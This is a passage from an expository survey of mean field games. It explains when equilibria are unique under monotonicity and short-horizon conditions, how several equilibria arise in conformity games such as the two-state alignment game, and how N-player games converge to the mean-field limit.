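for any two distributions m₁ and m₂. Take two solutions (V₁, m₁) and (V₂, m₂) of the forward-backward system for an agent who moves along a line. Multiplying the difference in values by the difference in densities and integrating by parts gives

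d/dt ∫ (V₁ − V₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx = −½ ∫ (m₁ + m₂)(∂V₁/∂x − ∂V₂/∂x)² dx − ∫ [ F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂) ] (m₁ − m₂) dx.

The right-hand side is never positive, so the integral on the left never increases. The integral starts at zero, because both populations have the same initial density, and is non-negative at the end, because G is monotone, so it must be zero throughout. The two value functions therefore have the same slope wherever there are players, so the players move at the same velocities and the flows coincide.

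Höfer adapts the monotonicity argument to stationary equilibria with discounting. An additional term, proportional to −∫ (log m₁ − log m₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx, is negative unless the densities m₁ and m₂ are equal, so a monotone game has at most one stationary equilibrium. Dianetti and colleagues prove uniqueness for single-period games and show that the equilibrium value is monotone when the costs are, so they can build an equilibrium of a multi-period game by solving one period at a time, starting from the last.

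The integration by parts requires V to be smooth enough, which random movement by the players usually ensures. Graber and Mészáros (2022) prove in *On Monotonicity Conditions for Mean Field Games* that without this randomness, there can be several equilibria even when the condition holds.

In a version of their example, all players start at 0 and have four units of time to move away, where moving at speed u costs u²/2 per unit of time. A player who ends at x incurs a further cost φ(x)S, where φ(x) = 1/(1 + x²) and S is the population's average of φ. The function φ can represent exposure to a searchlight at 0. For two populations with averages S₁ and S₂, the monotonicity integral equals (S₁ − S₂)², so the condition holds. If S = 1/2, ending at y has a total cost of y²/8 + 1/(2(1 + y²)), which is smallest at y = 1 and y = −1. Since φ is 1/2 at both points, S is 1/2 whether the players all go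 right, all go left or split in any proportion, so each of these outcomes is an equilibrium.

In such games, Lasry–Lions monotonicity determines the value function but not the distribution. Ties like this one are common. Graber and Mészáros show that, for any bounded continuous terminal cost that isn't convex, some starting point has at least two best destinations once the horizon is long enough. But a tie at a single point matters only if a positive share of the population starts there. According to *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (Mészáros and Mou, 2021), Lasry–Lions monotonicity does give uniqueness with noise, and also without it as long as the population's density stays bounded.

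### Short time horizons

A short enough time horizon can guarantee uniqueness. Players can't move far in that time, whatever they expect, so the population's flow depends too weakly on their forecast to support two equilibria. Bardi and Fischer (2017) prove this in *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* and trace the idea to a 2009 lecture by Lions. Their theorem doesn't require monotone costs. Its main requirement is a smooth Hamiltonian, which means that the optimal velocity changes gradually with the slope of V. The same proof gives uniqueness over any horizon if the costs depend weakly enough on the population.

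Bardi and Fischer's examples show how uniqueness depends on the horizon and the smoothness of the Hamiltonian. Players on a line have a top speed of 1 and a running cost of ku²/2 for velocity u. Their average starting position is 0. Their terminal cost is −βxM, where M is the average final position, so they do better by ending up on the same side as the crowd. Since the value function V has slope −βM everywhere, all players choose velocity βM/k, capped at the top speed. If the horizon T is shorter than k/β, M = 0 is the only equilibrium. If T is longer, M = T and M = −T are also equilibria. When effort has no cost (k = 0), moving at top speed is optimal whenever M ≠ 0, so M = T and M = −T are equilibria for every T > 0.

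A game is short in this sense if the population can't change much during it. The herding version of the two-option game lasts only one move but has three equilibria, because players can jump from one option to the other.

Short-horizon results also exist for games in which costs depend on what other players are doing as well as where they are. *On Classical Solutions to the Mean Field Game System of Controls* (2019) contains one, and its author believes the restriction to short horizons is essential because simulations of a discretised version found several solutions. Fujii and Takahashi (2021) model how securities prices form in *Equilibrium Price Formation with a Major Player and its Mean Field Limit*, and note that a short-term solution does not require monotonicity. For longer periods they need, roughly, demand to fall when prices rise, which they interpret as ruling out price bubbles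 and crashes.

### Displacement monotonicity

Lasry–Lions monotonicity compares the costs of places. Displacement monotonicity compares the positions of players. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions of a randomly chosen player in two scenarios, in which the population has the distributions m₁ and m₂. The terminal cost is displacement monotone if

E[ ( ∂G/∂x(X₁, m₁) − ∂G/∂x(X₂, m₂) ) (X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0

for every such pair. On average, a player who is further to the right also faces a higher marginal cost of moving right. For a running cost L(x, v, m), the corresponding condition adds the same expression for the velocity v.

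Mészáros and Mou prove that this condition, together with regularity assumptions, guarantees exactly one equilibrium for any horizon, with or without noise. They also prove that when two populations start from different distributions, the distance between their flows is never more than a constant times the initial distance.

If the running cost is u²/2 + F(x, m), a simple argument proves uniqueness. Follow one player through two supposed equilibria, with the same starting point and the same random jolts. Optimality requires that the velocity u change at the expected rate ∂F/∂x and end at −∂G/∂x. Therefore

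d/dt E[ (X₁ − X₂)(u₁ − u₂) ] = E[ (u₁ − u₂)² ] + E[ (X₁ − X₂)( ∂F/∂x(X₁, m₁) − ∂F/∂x(X₂, m₂) ) ].

If F is displacement monotone, the right-hand side is never negative, so the expectation on the left can't fall. It starts at zero, and if G is displacement monotone, it can't end above zero. So it stays at zero and the velocities are equal.

Suppose the terminal cost is G(x, m) = κx²/2 − βxM, where M is again the average final position and speed is unlimited. With D = X₁ − X₂, the expression in the condition is κE[D²] − β(E[D])². Since E[D²] is at least (E[D])², the condition holds exactly when κ is at least 0 and at least β. If κ = β = 1, the cost is (x − M)²/2 apart from a term that doesn't depend on x, so players want to be near the average. The Lasry–Lions integral is −β(M₁ − M₂)², which is negative for M₁ ≠ M₂ whenever players attract each other (β > 0). The equilibrium is still unique,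 because the players' moves towards M average to zero and M stays at the starting average.

Displacement monotonicity also excludes games that Lasry–Lions monotonicity covers, since it requires costs to be convex in the player's own position. Suppose that the terminal cost has two separate local minima and doesn't depend on the population. The Lasry–Lions integral is zero, so the condition holds, and with noise the equilibrium is unique. Displacement monotonicity fails because the cost isn't convex between the minima.

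### Two ways to be halfway between two crowds

Potential games help explain why neither condition implies the other. In these games, G(x, m) is the rate at which some function U of the population changes when a little mass is added at x. *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022) states that Lasry–Lions monotonicity is then equivalent to U being convex in the distribution, and displacement monotonicity to U being convex in the random position of a player. *Weak solutions to the master equation of potential mean field games* (2022) explains that the two kinds of convexity differ in how one moves from one population to another.

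Suppose one crowd stands at 0 and another at 1. Mixing the two distributions equally puts half the people at 0 and half at 1, while moving each crowd halfway towards the other puts everyone at 1/2. Let U be half the variance of positions, which is the potential of the cost (x − M)²/2. U is zero for each original crowd and for the crowd at 1/2, but 1/8 for the mixture, so it is not convex under mixing, although it is convex under movement. For the landscape with two valleys, U is the average height at which people stand. This U is linear, and therefore convex, under mixing, but it is not convex under movement because it rises if two crowds in different valleys meet on the hill between them.

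*Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* (2021) uses this difference to construct costs that are displacement monotone but violate the Lasry–Lions condition. It takes a cost that violates the condition and has bounded derivatives, and adds a sufficiently convex function of the player's own position, the role κ plays in the example above. This makes the cost displacement monotone without changing the interaction, so the Lasry–Lions condition still fails. Either kind of monotonicity can be enough for uniqueness. For one-shot games, *Particle system approximation of Nash equilibria in large games* (2025) proves uniqueness under the strict version of either condition, without assuming weak interactions.

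### Conditions on the response itself

Graber and Mészáros add two conditions that apply to the map from forecasts to outcomes. Suppose that the population affects costs only through a summary σ, such as an average. For every forecast σ, let 𝓔(σ) be the set of values that the summary can take when everybody responds optimally. An equilibrium requires σ to belong to 𝓔(σ). The first condition, in its strict form, is

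(τ₁ − τ₂) · (σ₁ − σ₂) < |σ₁ − σ₂|²

for all σ₁ ≠ σ₂, all τ₁ in 𝓔(σ₁) and all τ₂ in 𝓔(σ₂). If σ₁ and σ₂ were two equilibrium values, one could choose τ₁ = σ₁ and τ₂ = σ₂, and the two sides would be equal. So there is at most one.

When σ is a number, the condition requires the response to rise less steeply than the diagonal. A contraction must also not fall too steeply. In the effort game from the previous section, where the best response to an average effort m is cm + b, the contraction argument covers c between −1 and 1, while this condition covers every c below 1. It also covers the two-option game under congestion, where the best response drops from 1 to 0, but not under herding, where it jumps from 0 to 1.

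The second condition is the same inequality for random final positions:

E[ (Y₁ − Y₂)(X₁ − X₂) ] ≤ E[ (X₁ − X₂)² ],

where Y₁ is an optimal final position for a player who expects the population to end up distributed like X₁, and likewise for Y₂. It holds, for example, if the terminal cost is e⁻ˣ times 2 plus the population's average of sin x, a cost that is neither Lasry–Lions nor displacement monotone.

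A game with a price illustrates the first condition. The terminal cost is xσ, where the price σ is the population's average of x³, and effort costs u²/2. A player who starts at x₀ ends at x₀ − Tσ, so a higher forecast price always leads to a lower realised price, and there is one equilibrium for every horizon T. However, the game violates both Lasry–Lions and displacement monotonicity. For this cost, both require that the difference in price between any two populations, multiplied by the difference in their average positions, is never negative. A population split evenly between 0 and 1.5 has a lower average position than one concentrated at 1 (0.75 against 1) but a higher price (about 1.69 against 1), so the product is negative.

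Other games satisfy an older condition but violate both new ones. Let σ be half the population's average of x², and let the terminal cost be x²/(2√σ) when σ is at least 1, so a player far from the origin has a lower terminal cost if the others are far out too. Graber and Mészáros show that this cost, suitably extended to smaller σ, is displacement monotone, so the equilibrium is unique. But with T = 1 and an average squared starting position above 16, the response has a slope greater than 1 near σ = 1.

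None of the four conditions implies any of the others, although the example that separates the two new ones restricts how spread out the starting distribution may be. The new conditions are harder to check because they depend on 𝓔, which is known only after solving the player's problem for every forecast, whereas Lasry–Lions and displacement monotonicity are properties of the cost functions. The first new condition also guarantees only that σ is unique. In the searchlight game, for example, S is 1/2 in every equilibrium, but the population can split in any proportion.

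### Games of controls: finding one trajectory

In a game of controls, a player's costs depend on the other players' actions, so the Lasry–Lions condition compares joint distributions of states and actions. *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) recalls that this condition, combined with convex costs, gives uniqueness. Displacement monotonicity also extends to these games, and *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) uses it to prove that there is at most one equilibrium, even when some of the noise is common to all players.

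Many economic models satisfy neither condition but have a helpful structure, because players respond only to one aggregate path Q(t), such as total output. Graber and Matter (2024), in *New Uniqueness Results for a Mean Field Game of Controls*, define the error map

E[Q](t) = Q(t) − the average action at time t when everyone responds optimally to the whole path Q.

Q is an equilibrium path exactly when E[Q] = 0. The condition (Σ) requires, in its strict form, that

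∫ ( E[Q₁](t) − E[Q₂](t) ) ( Q₁(t) − Q₂(t) ) dt > 0

for any two different paths, so that E can't be zero at both. This extends the condition on σ to whole paths. If the path determines each player's best response, it also determines the population's flow.

Graber and Matter show that (Σ) holds when the running cost L(x, v, Q) is sufficiently convex in position and velocity compared with its dependence on Q. If its curvature in (x, v) is at least c and its mixed derivatives with Q are at most K in absolute value, then c² > 2K² and a convex terminal cost are sufficient. For L = x² + v² + xQ, c = 2 and K = 1, so with a convex terminal cost there is exactly one equilibrium for every horizon. This cost is displacement monotone but not Lasry–Lions monotone.

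Their main application is to producers who extract an exhaustible resource. A producer with output q sells at the price P(q + εQ), where Q is average output and ε measures how strongly producers compete. For a family of demand curves with slope −qˢ, where s is between −1 and 0, they prove uniqueness for ε < 2. Earlier proofs needed ε to be very small. Equilibrium output is constant over time, so finding the equilibrium means finding one number instead of a path. Neither Lasry–Lions nor displacement monotonicity holds. For example, the Lasry–Lions expression has the wrong sign if everyone in one population produces the same amount and another population produces slightly more on average but less evenly. Even the bound of 2 looks unnecessary. Whatever the value of ε, a producer's marginal revenue falls when the others produce more, so its best response is to produce less, and a decreasing best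 response can equal average output at only one value.

Condition (Σ) fails if players match the aggregate one for one. Suppose effort v brings a benefit of vQ and costs v²/2 at every moment. The best response to any path Q is Q itself, so E is zero everywhere and every path is an equilibrium.

### When the conditions fail

Each of these conditions is sufficient for uniqueness, but none is necessary. The simplest example of a game that violates them but has only one equilibrium is the herding game with a baseline advantage a larger than β. The Lasry–Lions sum is still +2β(p − p′)², but option 1 has a higher payoff than option 0 at every share, so the only equilibrium is p = 1.

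For the cost κx²/2 − βxM with β > κ ≥ 0, both Lasry–Lions and displacement monotonicity fail. If M₀ is the average starting position, an equilibrium requires M = M₀ + T(β − κ)M. This equation has exactly one solution for every horizon T except T = 1/(β − κ), where every M is a solution if M₀ = 0 and none is otherwise. In this family, displacement monotonicity is therefore necessary and sufficient for uniqueness at all horizons, but its failure does not rule out uniqueness at a particular horizon.

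An equilibrium can be unique even when players have more than one optimal action. Graber and Mészáros construct a game in which players from one starting point have two equally good destinations. Only one split of players between the destinations reproduces the aggregate they took as given, as equilibrium requires. The costs in this game generally violate Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

For some classes of games, there is only a small gap between the conditions that guarantee uniqueness and those that allow several equilibria. Bardi and Fischer consider running costs αxM and terminal costs βxM, where x is the player's position, M is the current average position, and positive coefficients mean that players avoid the crowd. The equilibrium is unique if α > 0 and β ≥ 0. With a limited speed, there are several equilibria for some starting distributions if α ≤ 0 and β < 0. Bardi and Fischer conclude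 that monotonicity is close to a sharp condition for uniqueness. This is partly because the costs are linear in x. Graber and Mészáros show that Lasry–Lions and displacement monotonicity coincide for such terminal costs, which lack the convexity that can make displacement monotonicity hold when Lasry–Lions monotonicity fails.

When two populations interact, Bardi and Fischer's sufficient condition for uniqueness requires players to be averse to crowds of their own kind, and this aversion to be stronger than the interaction between the populations. Their examples of multiple equilibria lie further from that condition than in the case of one population. *Mean Field Games of Controls* studies an "anti-monotonicity" condition, which reverses monotonicity. Graber and Mészáros note that it can also lead to uniqueness if it is strong enough and the Hamiltonian has a suitable structure, and they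 expect further criteria to be found.

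## How do several equilibria arise?

Under Lasry–Lions monotonicity, options become less attractive as they become more popular, which guarantees a unique equilibrium. *On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) analyses a small game that reverses this condition. The game is simple enough to solve completely, and the solution shows exactly when extra equilibria appear and who gains from them.

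### The two-state alignment game

At each time from 0 to T, a player is in state −1 or state 1. The player chooses a rate α ≥ 0 of switching states, which costs α²/2 per unit of time and gives a probability α dt of switching in a short time dt. Let m be the mean state of the population, so that a share (1 + m)/2 of the players is in state 1. At time T, a player in state x has a final cost of −mx. If m = 0.5, for example, players in state 1 gain 0.5 and players in state −1 lose 0.5. The Lasry–Lions sum for this final cost is −(m − m′)², which is negative whenever m ≠ m′, so the cost is not monotone.

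Let V(t, x) be the least expected cost from time t onwards for a player in state x, and let z(t) = V(t, −1) − V(t, 1). This is the advantage of being in state 1. If z is positive, a player in state −1 who switches at rate α pays α²/2 and expects to gain αz per unit of time. The best rate is α = z, which reduces the expected cost by z²/2 per unit of time. As time passes and fewer chances to switch remain, V(t, −1) therefore rises at the rate z²/2. Players in state 1 stay there, so V(t, 1) is constant, and z′ = z²/2. If z is negative, the two states swap roles and z′ = −z²/2. Both cases fit into one equation,

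z′ = z|z|/2.

Now consider the population. If z is positive, players leave state −1 at rate z. They make up a share (1 − m)/2 of the population, and each unit of mass that switches raises the mean by 2, so m′ = z(1 − m). If z is negative, m′ = z(1 + m). Together,

m′ = −m|z| + z.

At time T, the cost is m(T) in state −1 and −m(T) in state 1, so z(T) = 2m(T). The initial mean m(0) is given. These equations form the game's forward-backward system, which has only two unknown functions.

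Write M for the final mean m(T), and suppose that M is positive. The equation for z then gives

z(t) = 2M / (1 + M(T − t)),

so the advantage of state 1 grows as the deadline approaches. The quantity 1 − m shrinks at the rate z, and the integral of z from 0 to T is 2 ln(1 + MT). Therefore

(1 − M)(1 + MT)² = 1 − m(0).

If the population starts evenly split, the right-hand side is 1. One solution is M = 0. Dividing the rest by M leaves T²M² + T(2 − T)M + 1 − 2T = 0, whose larger root is

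M = [T − 2 + √(T² + 4T)] / (2T).

This root is positive only if T is greater than 1/2, and by symmetry −M is then the final mean of another equilibrium. So there is one equilibrium for T up to 1/2 and three for every longer horizon.

When T = 1, the final means are 0, 0.618 and −0.618. In the equilibrium with M = 0.618, everybody expects 81% of the players to end up in state 1. Players in state −1 switch at a rate that rises from 0.76 to 1.24. By the deadline, 62% of those who started there have moved, which brings the share in state 1 to 81%. If everybody expects a tie instead, no one has a reason to switch, and a tie results.

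### Who gains in each equilibrium

If the population starts evenly split, every player's cost is 0 in the equilibrium where it stays evenly split. In the equilibrium that ends at M > 0, a player who starts in state 1 never switches and has a cost of −M. A player who starts in state −1 has an expected cost of −M + z(0) = M(1 − MT)/(1 + MT). The average cost across the population is −M²T/(1 + MT).

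| Horizon T | Final mean M | Cost for players who start in state −1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.218 | 0.167 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.146 | −0.236 |
| 2 | 0.866 | −0.232 | −0.549 |
| 4 | 0.957 | −0.561 | −0.759 |

On average, players do better when the population leans to one side, but they disagree about which side. At T = 1, players who start in state −1 have a cost of 0.146 if the population moves towards state 1, 0 if it stays evenly split, and −0.618 if it moves towards state −1. For horizons longer than 4/3, these players prefer even a majority in state 1 to an even split, because they have enough time to join it at low cost.

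### Why the horizon matters

Suppose that everyone forecasts a final mean M ≥ 0 and responds optimally. Starting from an even split, the final mean will actually be

R(M) = 1 − 1/(1 + MT)²,

and for negative forecasts the result is the mirror image. An equilibrium is a forecast with R(M) = M, a point where the graph of R meets the diagonal.

A small forecast M makes state 1 more attractive by about 2M. Players in state −1 switch at that rate for a time T, which raises the mean by about 2MT. If T is less than 1/2, the outcome is smaller than the forecast, and this is also true of larger forecasts because R flattens out. If T is greater than 1/2, a small forecast produces a larger outcome. At M = 1 the outcome is smaller than the forecast because some players always fail to switch in time, so the graph of R must cross the diagonal again between 0 and 1.

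Several equilibria arise here because players gain from being in the majority and have enough time to create the majority they expect. If they have too little time, the wish to conform isn't enough to produce several equilibria. If players preferred the minority, R would slope downwards and could meet the diagonal only once.

The initial split matters too. Suppose that m(0) is positive. There is always one equilibrium in which the initial majority grows. For the population to end up on the other side, at −K, the number K must satisfy

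(1 − K)(1 + KT)² = 1 + m(0).

For T > 1/2, the left-hand side is largest at K = (2T − 1)/(3T), where it exceeds 1 by

(2T − 1)²(T + 4) / (27T).

If m(0) is smaller than this threshold, two values of K work and there are three equilibria. If m(0) is larger, there is only one equilibrium, and if it equals the threshold, there are two. The same threshold applies to |m(0)| when the initial majority is in state −1.

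At T = 1 the threshold is 5/27, or about 0.185, so the majority can be reversed if 59% of the players start in state 1 but not if 60% do. With 55% in state 1 at the start, the possible final means are 0.68, −0.11 and −0.53. The threshold reaches 1 at T = 2, so for longer horizons there are three equilibria whatever the starting distribution.

There can be several equilibria even when all players start in the same state. If T = 3 and everyone starts in state 1, one equilibrium is for everyone to stay there, at a cost of −1 each. In another, the final mean is −0.84 and each player's expected cost is −0.36. In a third, the final mean is −0.19 and the expected cost is 0.05. Every player would be better off if all stayed, but a player who expects the others to leave does better by leaving too. Cecchin and colleagues show that the corresponding game with finitely many players has only one equilibrium,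 and that as the number of players grows, this equilibrium approaches the mean-field equilibrium in which the initial majority remains the majority.

### Other games with several equilibria

In Bardi and Fischer's game, players on a line want to end up on the same side as the crowd. The same reasoning explains why this game has several equilibria only when T is greater than k/β, where k is the cost of effort and β is the strength of the wish to conform. In that case, a small forecast M leads to an average final position of βTM/k, which is larger than M.

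In *On Non-Uniqueness in Mean Field Games*, Bayraktar and Zhang (2019) let players care about the crowd at every moment instead of only at the end. There are again two states, and switching at rate α costs α²/2, but the running cost of being in a state is now the share of the population in the other one. Players also jump between states involuntarily at rate η. The equilibrium is unique if η is at least 1/2. If η is smaller, the number of equilibria can grow without bound as the horizon gets longer.

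The threshold of 1/2 comes from how players respond to a small, lasting imbalance x in the population. The imbalance makes the more popular state better by about x/(2η), because involuntary jumps soon end the benefit of being there. Players respond to this advantage, but the jumps also keep mixing the population, so the resulting imbalance is about x/(4η²). This exceeds x only if η < 1/2.

When η = 0 and the population starts evenly split, Bayraktar and Zhang's formulas give three equilibria once T exceeds π/2, five once it exceeds 3π/2, and two more for each further π. In the first added pair, the population leans to one side and stays there. In the next pair, it leans one way and then crosses over to the other, and each later pair adds another crossing. Players foresee these changes and switch early enough to be with the majority most of the time.

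Guo and Laurière describe a game in which animals choose among n sites to avoid predators. Conformity is so strong in this game that the horizon hardly matters. If the whole group is at site j, an animal there receives a reward rʲ ≥ 0, and an animal anywhere else receives nothing. Each animal can reach any site in the first step, so a forecast can fulfil itself in one step. The Lasry–Lions sum for groups at sites i and j is rⁱ + rʲ, but monotonicity requires it to be negative.

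Guo and Laurière show that gathering at the site with the highest reward is an equilibrium, and that there are several equilibria if sites tie for the highest reward. Their argument works for every site with a positive reward, so there can be several equilibria without a tie. If one site has a reward of 1.5 and another 0.1, it is also an equilibrium for the whole group to gather at the worse one, since an animal that left alone would get nothing.

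They also searched for equilibria numerically in a version with five sites, three of which were worth 1.5. Their algorithm minimises a function that is zero exactly at the equilibria. For each of the three best sites, they started it 20 times from random points near the corresponding equilibrium. When the starting points were within 0.05 of the equilibrium, between 65% and 75% of the runs ended up closest to it. When they were within 1, only 25% to 45% did.

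*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) describes multiple equilibria as common in applications that violate monotonicity conditions. It gives examples of linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where multiple equilibria come from symmetries. It also notes that the equilibria form a lattice if the game is submodular, which roughly means that a player gains more from moving up when the others move up, as with the cost −mx. In a lattice, the equilibria are at least partially ordered, and any two have a least equilibrium above both and a greatest one below both.

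Conformity can also enter through the dynamics, as in the previous section's game, where a new method works better the more people try it. Several equilibria can also arise when expectations play no role, as in the epidemic game, which has two stationary equilibria with the same policy.

### Crossing paths

Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, gives a geometric picture of multiplicity. Graber's main example has the same costs as the price game in the previous section, u²/2 for effort and σx for ending at x, but the price σ now depends on the average final position η through a function f, so σ = f(η). Everybody moves at velocity −σ, so if the average starting position is ξ, an equilibrium must satisfy

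σ = f(ξ − σT).

If the final average is η, the price is f(η), so the average position at the start must have been η + f(η)T. Each η therefore gives one straight line on a graph of average position against time. If two of these lines meet at the starting time, the population can follow either of them, and the game has two equilibria.

If f never decreases, lines that end further to the right also start further to the right, so there is one equilibrium for every starting point. If f decreases somewhere, lines that end at different points can cross when traced back far enough. For smooth f whose steepest downward slope is −s, this first happens at T = 1/s. A decreasing f is again a form of conformity, since players have less reason to go left when the crowd ends further to the right.

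The extreme case is a step function, with f = 1 if the final average is negative and f = 0 otherwise. Suppose 0 ≤ ξ < T. If players expect a price of 0, nobody moves, the average stays at ξ and the price is 0, as expected. If they expect a price of 1, everybody moves left by T, the average becomes negative and the price is 1, again as expected.

Graber points out that σ, as a function of the horizon and the starting average, formally solves the Burgers equation,

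∂σ/∂T + σ ∂σ/∂ξ = 0,

a standard model of how shock waves form. The lines are its characteristics, along which σ is constant. A shock forms where characteristics cross, as when fast cars catch up with slow ones ahead.

The two-state game has the same structure, but its paths are curved. A final mean M ≥ 0 requires a starting mean of 1 − (1 − M)(1 + MT)². For T ≤ 1/2, the starting mean increases with M, so the paths never meet. For T > 1/2, it decreases at first, so some different final means share the same starting mean. Cecchin and colleagues derive a similar one-dimensional equation for z from the master equation, which describes the equilibrium value as a function of time, the player's own state and the population distribution. Once the paths cross, the master equation has no smooth solution, only several weaker ones that can have jumps.

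### Several equilibria on open sets of games

Some games have several equilibria only at exact parameter values. For instance, the game from the previous section with terminal cost κx²/2 − βxM has several equilibria only if T is exactly 1/(β − κ).

The equilibria of the two-state game are more robust. At T = 1, the graph of R has slope 2 where it meets the diagonal at 0 and slope 0.47 where it meets it at ±0.618. Since it crosses the diagonal at an angle at all three points, a small change to the game moves the crossings but doesn't remove them. For example, raising m(0) from 0 to 0.1 shifts all three final means but leaves three equilibria. The graph is tangent to the diagonal only at the threshold, where a small change can create or destroy equilibria.

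Bressan and Nguyen (2022), in *Generic Properties of First Order Mean Field Games*, prove that this robustness extends beyond small examples. They study games without noise in which the control enters the dynamics linearly. They call an equilibrium structurally stable if, after any small enough change to the dynamics, costs and starting positions, the new game has an equilibrium close to the original equilibrium.

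One way to construct equilibria starts with an ordinary control problem for one agent and a trajectory x* that satisfies the first-order conditions for optimality but need not be optimal. Adding the cost κ|x − b|² at every moment, where b is the average position of the players, turns the problem into a game. If everybody follows x*, this cost and its slope are zero, so x* still satisfies the first-order conditions. If κ is large enough, the cost also makes each player's problem convex enough for those conditions to guarantee optimality. Following x* is then a player's best response when everyone else follows it, so x* is an equilibrium.

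Every trajectory that satisfies the first-order conditions can become an equilibrium in this way, so a control problem with two such trajectories leads to a game with at least two equilibria. If each trajectory also meets a non-degeneracy condition, both equilibria are structurally stable, so every game close enough to this one also has at least two equilibria.

One of Bressan and Nguyen's examples resembles the searchlight game. All players start at 0 and pay u² + 1/(1 + x²) + κ(x − b)² per unit of time. The middle term makes it costly to be near 0, and the last makes it costly to be away from the group. For κ > 1 and T > 2, there are at least three equilibria, in which everybody stays at 0, goes right or goes left. Along each of them, the position y satisfies

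y″ = −y/(1 + y²)², with y(0) = 0 and y′(T) = 0.

Near 0 the equation is approximately y″ = −y. Its solution sin t has zero slope at t = π/2, so paths leading away from 0 begin to appear when the horizon reaches π/2.

All three equilibria are structurally stable, apart from the one at 0 when T is an odd multiple of π/2. When players repeatedly best-respond to the latest flow, however, the equilibria in which the group leaves 0 are stable and the one at 0 is unstable. With κ = 2 and T = 2, for example, certain small deviations from 0 in the forecast lead to a best response that deviates about 1.24 times as much. *Two-point boundary value problems for quasi-monotone dynamical systems* (2025) describes another class of games with at least two equilibria that are stable under repeated best response.

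Because κ > 1, every forecast in this example has exactly one best response, yet three forecasts reproduce themselves. The multiplicity therefore doesn't come from ties, unlike in the searchlight game. Bressan and Nguyen show that unique best responses are typical when the starting positions are spread out with a bounded density. For nearly all terminal costs, almost every player then has only one optimal trajectory for each aggregate path in a large bounded set, so an equilibrium without randomisation exists. Here "nearly all" means that the exceptions lie outside a countable intersection of open dense sets, which doesn't imply that they have probability zero.

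There are also open sets of games with exactly one equilibrium, so neither uniqueness nor multiplicity is exceptional. Bressan and Nguyen conjecture that a typical game in their class has finitely many equilibria, all of them structurally stable.

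## Which equilibria do large finite games approach?

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it describes games with many players. One way to check this is to give the mean-field policy to N players and compute how much any of them could gain by deviating. Another is to solve the N-player game exactly and see what its equilibria approach as N grows. When a game has several mean-field equilibria, the gain from deviating usually becomes small for all of them as N grows, but the exact N-player equilibria may not approach some of them.

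### Using the mean-field policy in a finite game

Let π be a mean-field equilibrium policy that uses only optimal actions in every state, in a game with finitely many states, actions and dates whose rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the mean-field term. If N players start from states drawn independently from μ₀ and all use π, no player can gain more than C/√N by deviating, where C doesn't depend on N. The players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium whenever N is at least (C/ε)². This holds even if the deviator can observe all the other players, although π uses only the date and the player's own state.

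The proof first shows that one deviator hardly affects the crowd. The other N − 1 players have almost independent luck, so the empirical distribution differs from the mean-field flow ν by about 1/√N on average, and the deviator adds an error of order 1/N. Next, by the backward recursion from the first section,

rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ≤ Vₜ(s)

for every action a. Replacing νₜ by the actual distribution changes the left-hand side by at most a constant times the distance between them. Adding up these errors over all dates shows that a deviator can expect at most the mean-field value plus a term of order 1/√N. For a player who uses π the inequality is an equality, so this player can expect at least the mean-field value minus a similar term. The possible gain is the sum of the two errors.

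If the rewards and transition probabilities are only continuous, the gain still goes to zero, but perhaps more slowly. Without continuity the theorem can fail. Suppose the reward for option 1 is 1 higher than the reward for option 0, except that the two are equal if exactly half the population picks option 1. Then everyone choosing by a fair coin toss is an equilibrium of the mean-field game. But a large finite group of coin-tossers almost never splits exactly in half, so a player who always picks option 1 gains almost 1/2.

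Theorems of this kind go back to Huang and colleagues and now cover many continuous-time games. In *Convergence to the mean field game limit*, Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2020) point to one exception, a game with absorption, where players can leave permanently.

### The master equation

Exact N-player equilibria are harder to study, partly because they depend on what players can observe. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player's action is a function of the random shocks. In a closed-loop equilibrium, it is a function of everybody's states, so a player who deviates can also change what the others do. The value functions in a closed-loop equilibrium solve a large system of coupled equations, the Nash system. In a symmetric game, a player's value depends only on time, the player's own state and the distribution of the others' states, but it is a different function for each N.

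The natural guess is that these functions converge to a single function U(t, x, m), the least expected cost for a player at x when the population has distribution m and everyone plays the equilibrium from then on. The equation for U is the master equation. It is simplest in discrete time, where Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, write it essentially as

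U(t, x, m) = min over a of [ cost(x, m, a) + Σ a(y) U(t + h, y, m⁺) ].

Here h is the time step, a(y) is the probability of moving to y, and m⁺ is the distribution that follows m when every agent makes the minimising choice. This is the recursion for a single agent with the population distribution as an additional state.

For the agent from the first section who moves along a line, the master equation is

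−∂U/∂t = (σ²/2) ∂²U/∂x² − ½ (∂U/∂x)² + F(x, m) + ∫ [ (σ²/2) ∂D/∂y − D(t, x, m, y) ∂U/∂x(t, y, m) ] dm(y),

where D(t, x, m, y) measures how U(t, x, m) changes when people at y move slightly to the right. Without the integral, this is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for a frozen population. The integral adds the effect of the crowd's own movement, through noise and through the velocity −∂U/∂x that everybody chooses. A policy based on U responds to the actual distribution, so players can adjust if the population leaves its expected path.

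Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) prove in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* that a smooth solution U of the master equation implies convergence. They insert U into the Nash system, using the empirical distribution of a player's N − 1 opponents as m. Since U is smooth, it changes by only about 1/N when one opponent moves, so it nearly solves the Nash system, with an error that vanishes as N grows. The exact value functions differ from U by at most order 1/N on average over the players. The equilibrium paths also converge, and in d dimensions the expected largest distance between a player's path and its mean-field counterpart is at most of order N^(−1/(d+8)). This bound shrinks slowly. In one dimension, halving it takes 512 times as many players.

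The convergence proof requires a smooth U but doesn't use Lasry–Lions monotonicity directly. Cardaliaguet and colleagues need monotonicity to show that U is smooth over long horizons, and a short horizon can replace that assumption. A smooth U determines everyone's velocity at every moment, so each starting distribution leads to only one equilibrium. The method therefore can't handle games with several equilibria from the same start.

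### The alignment game with N players

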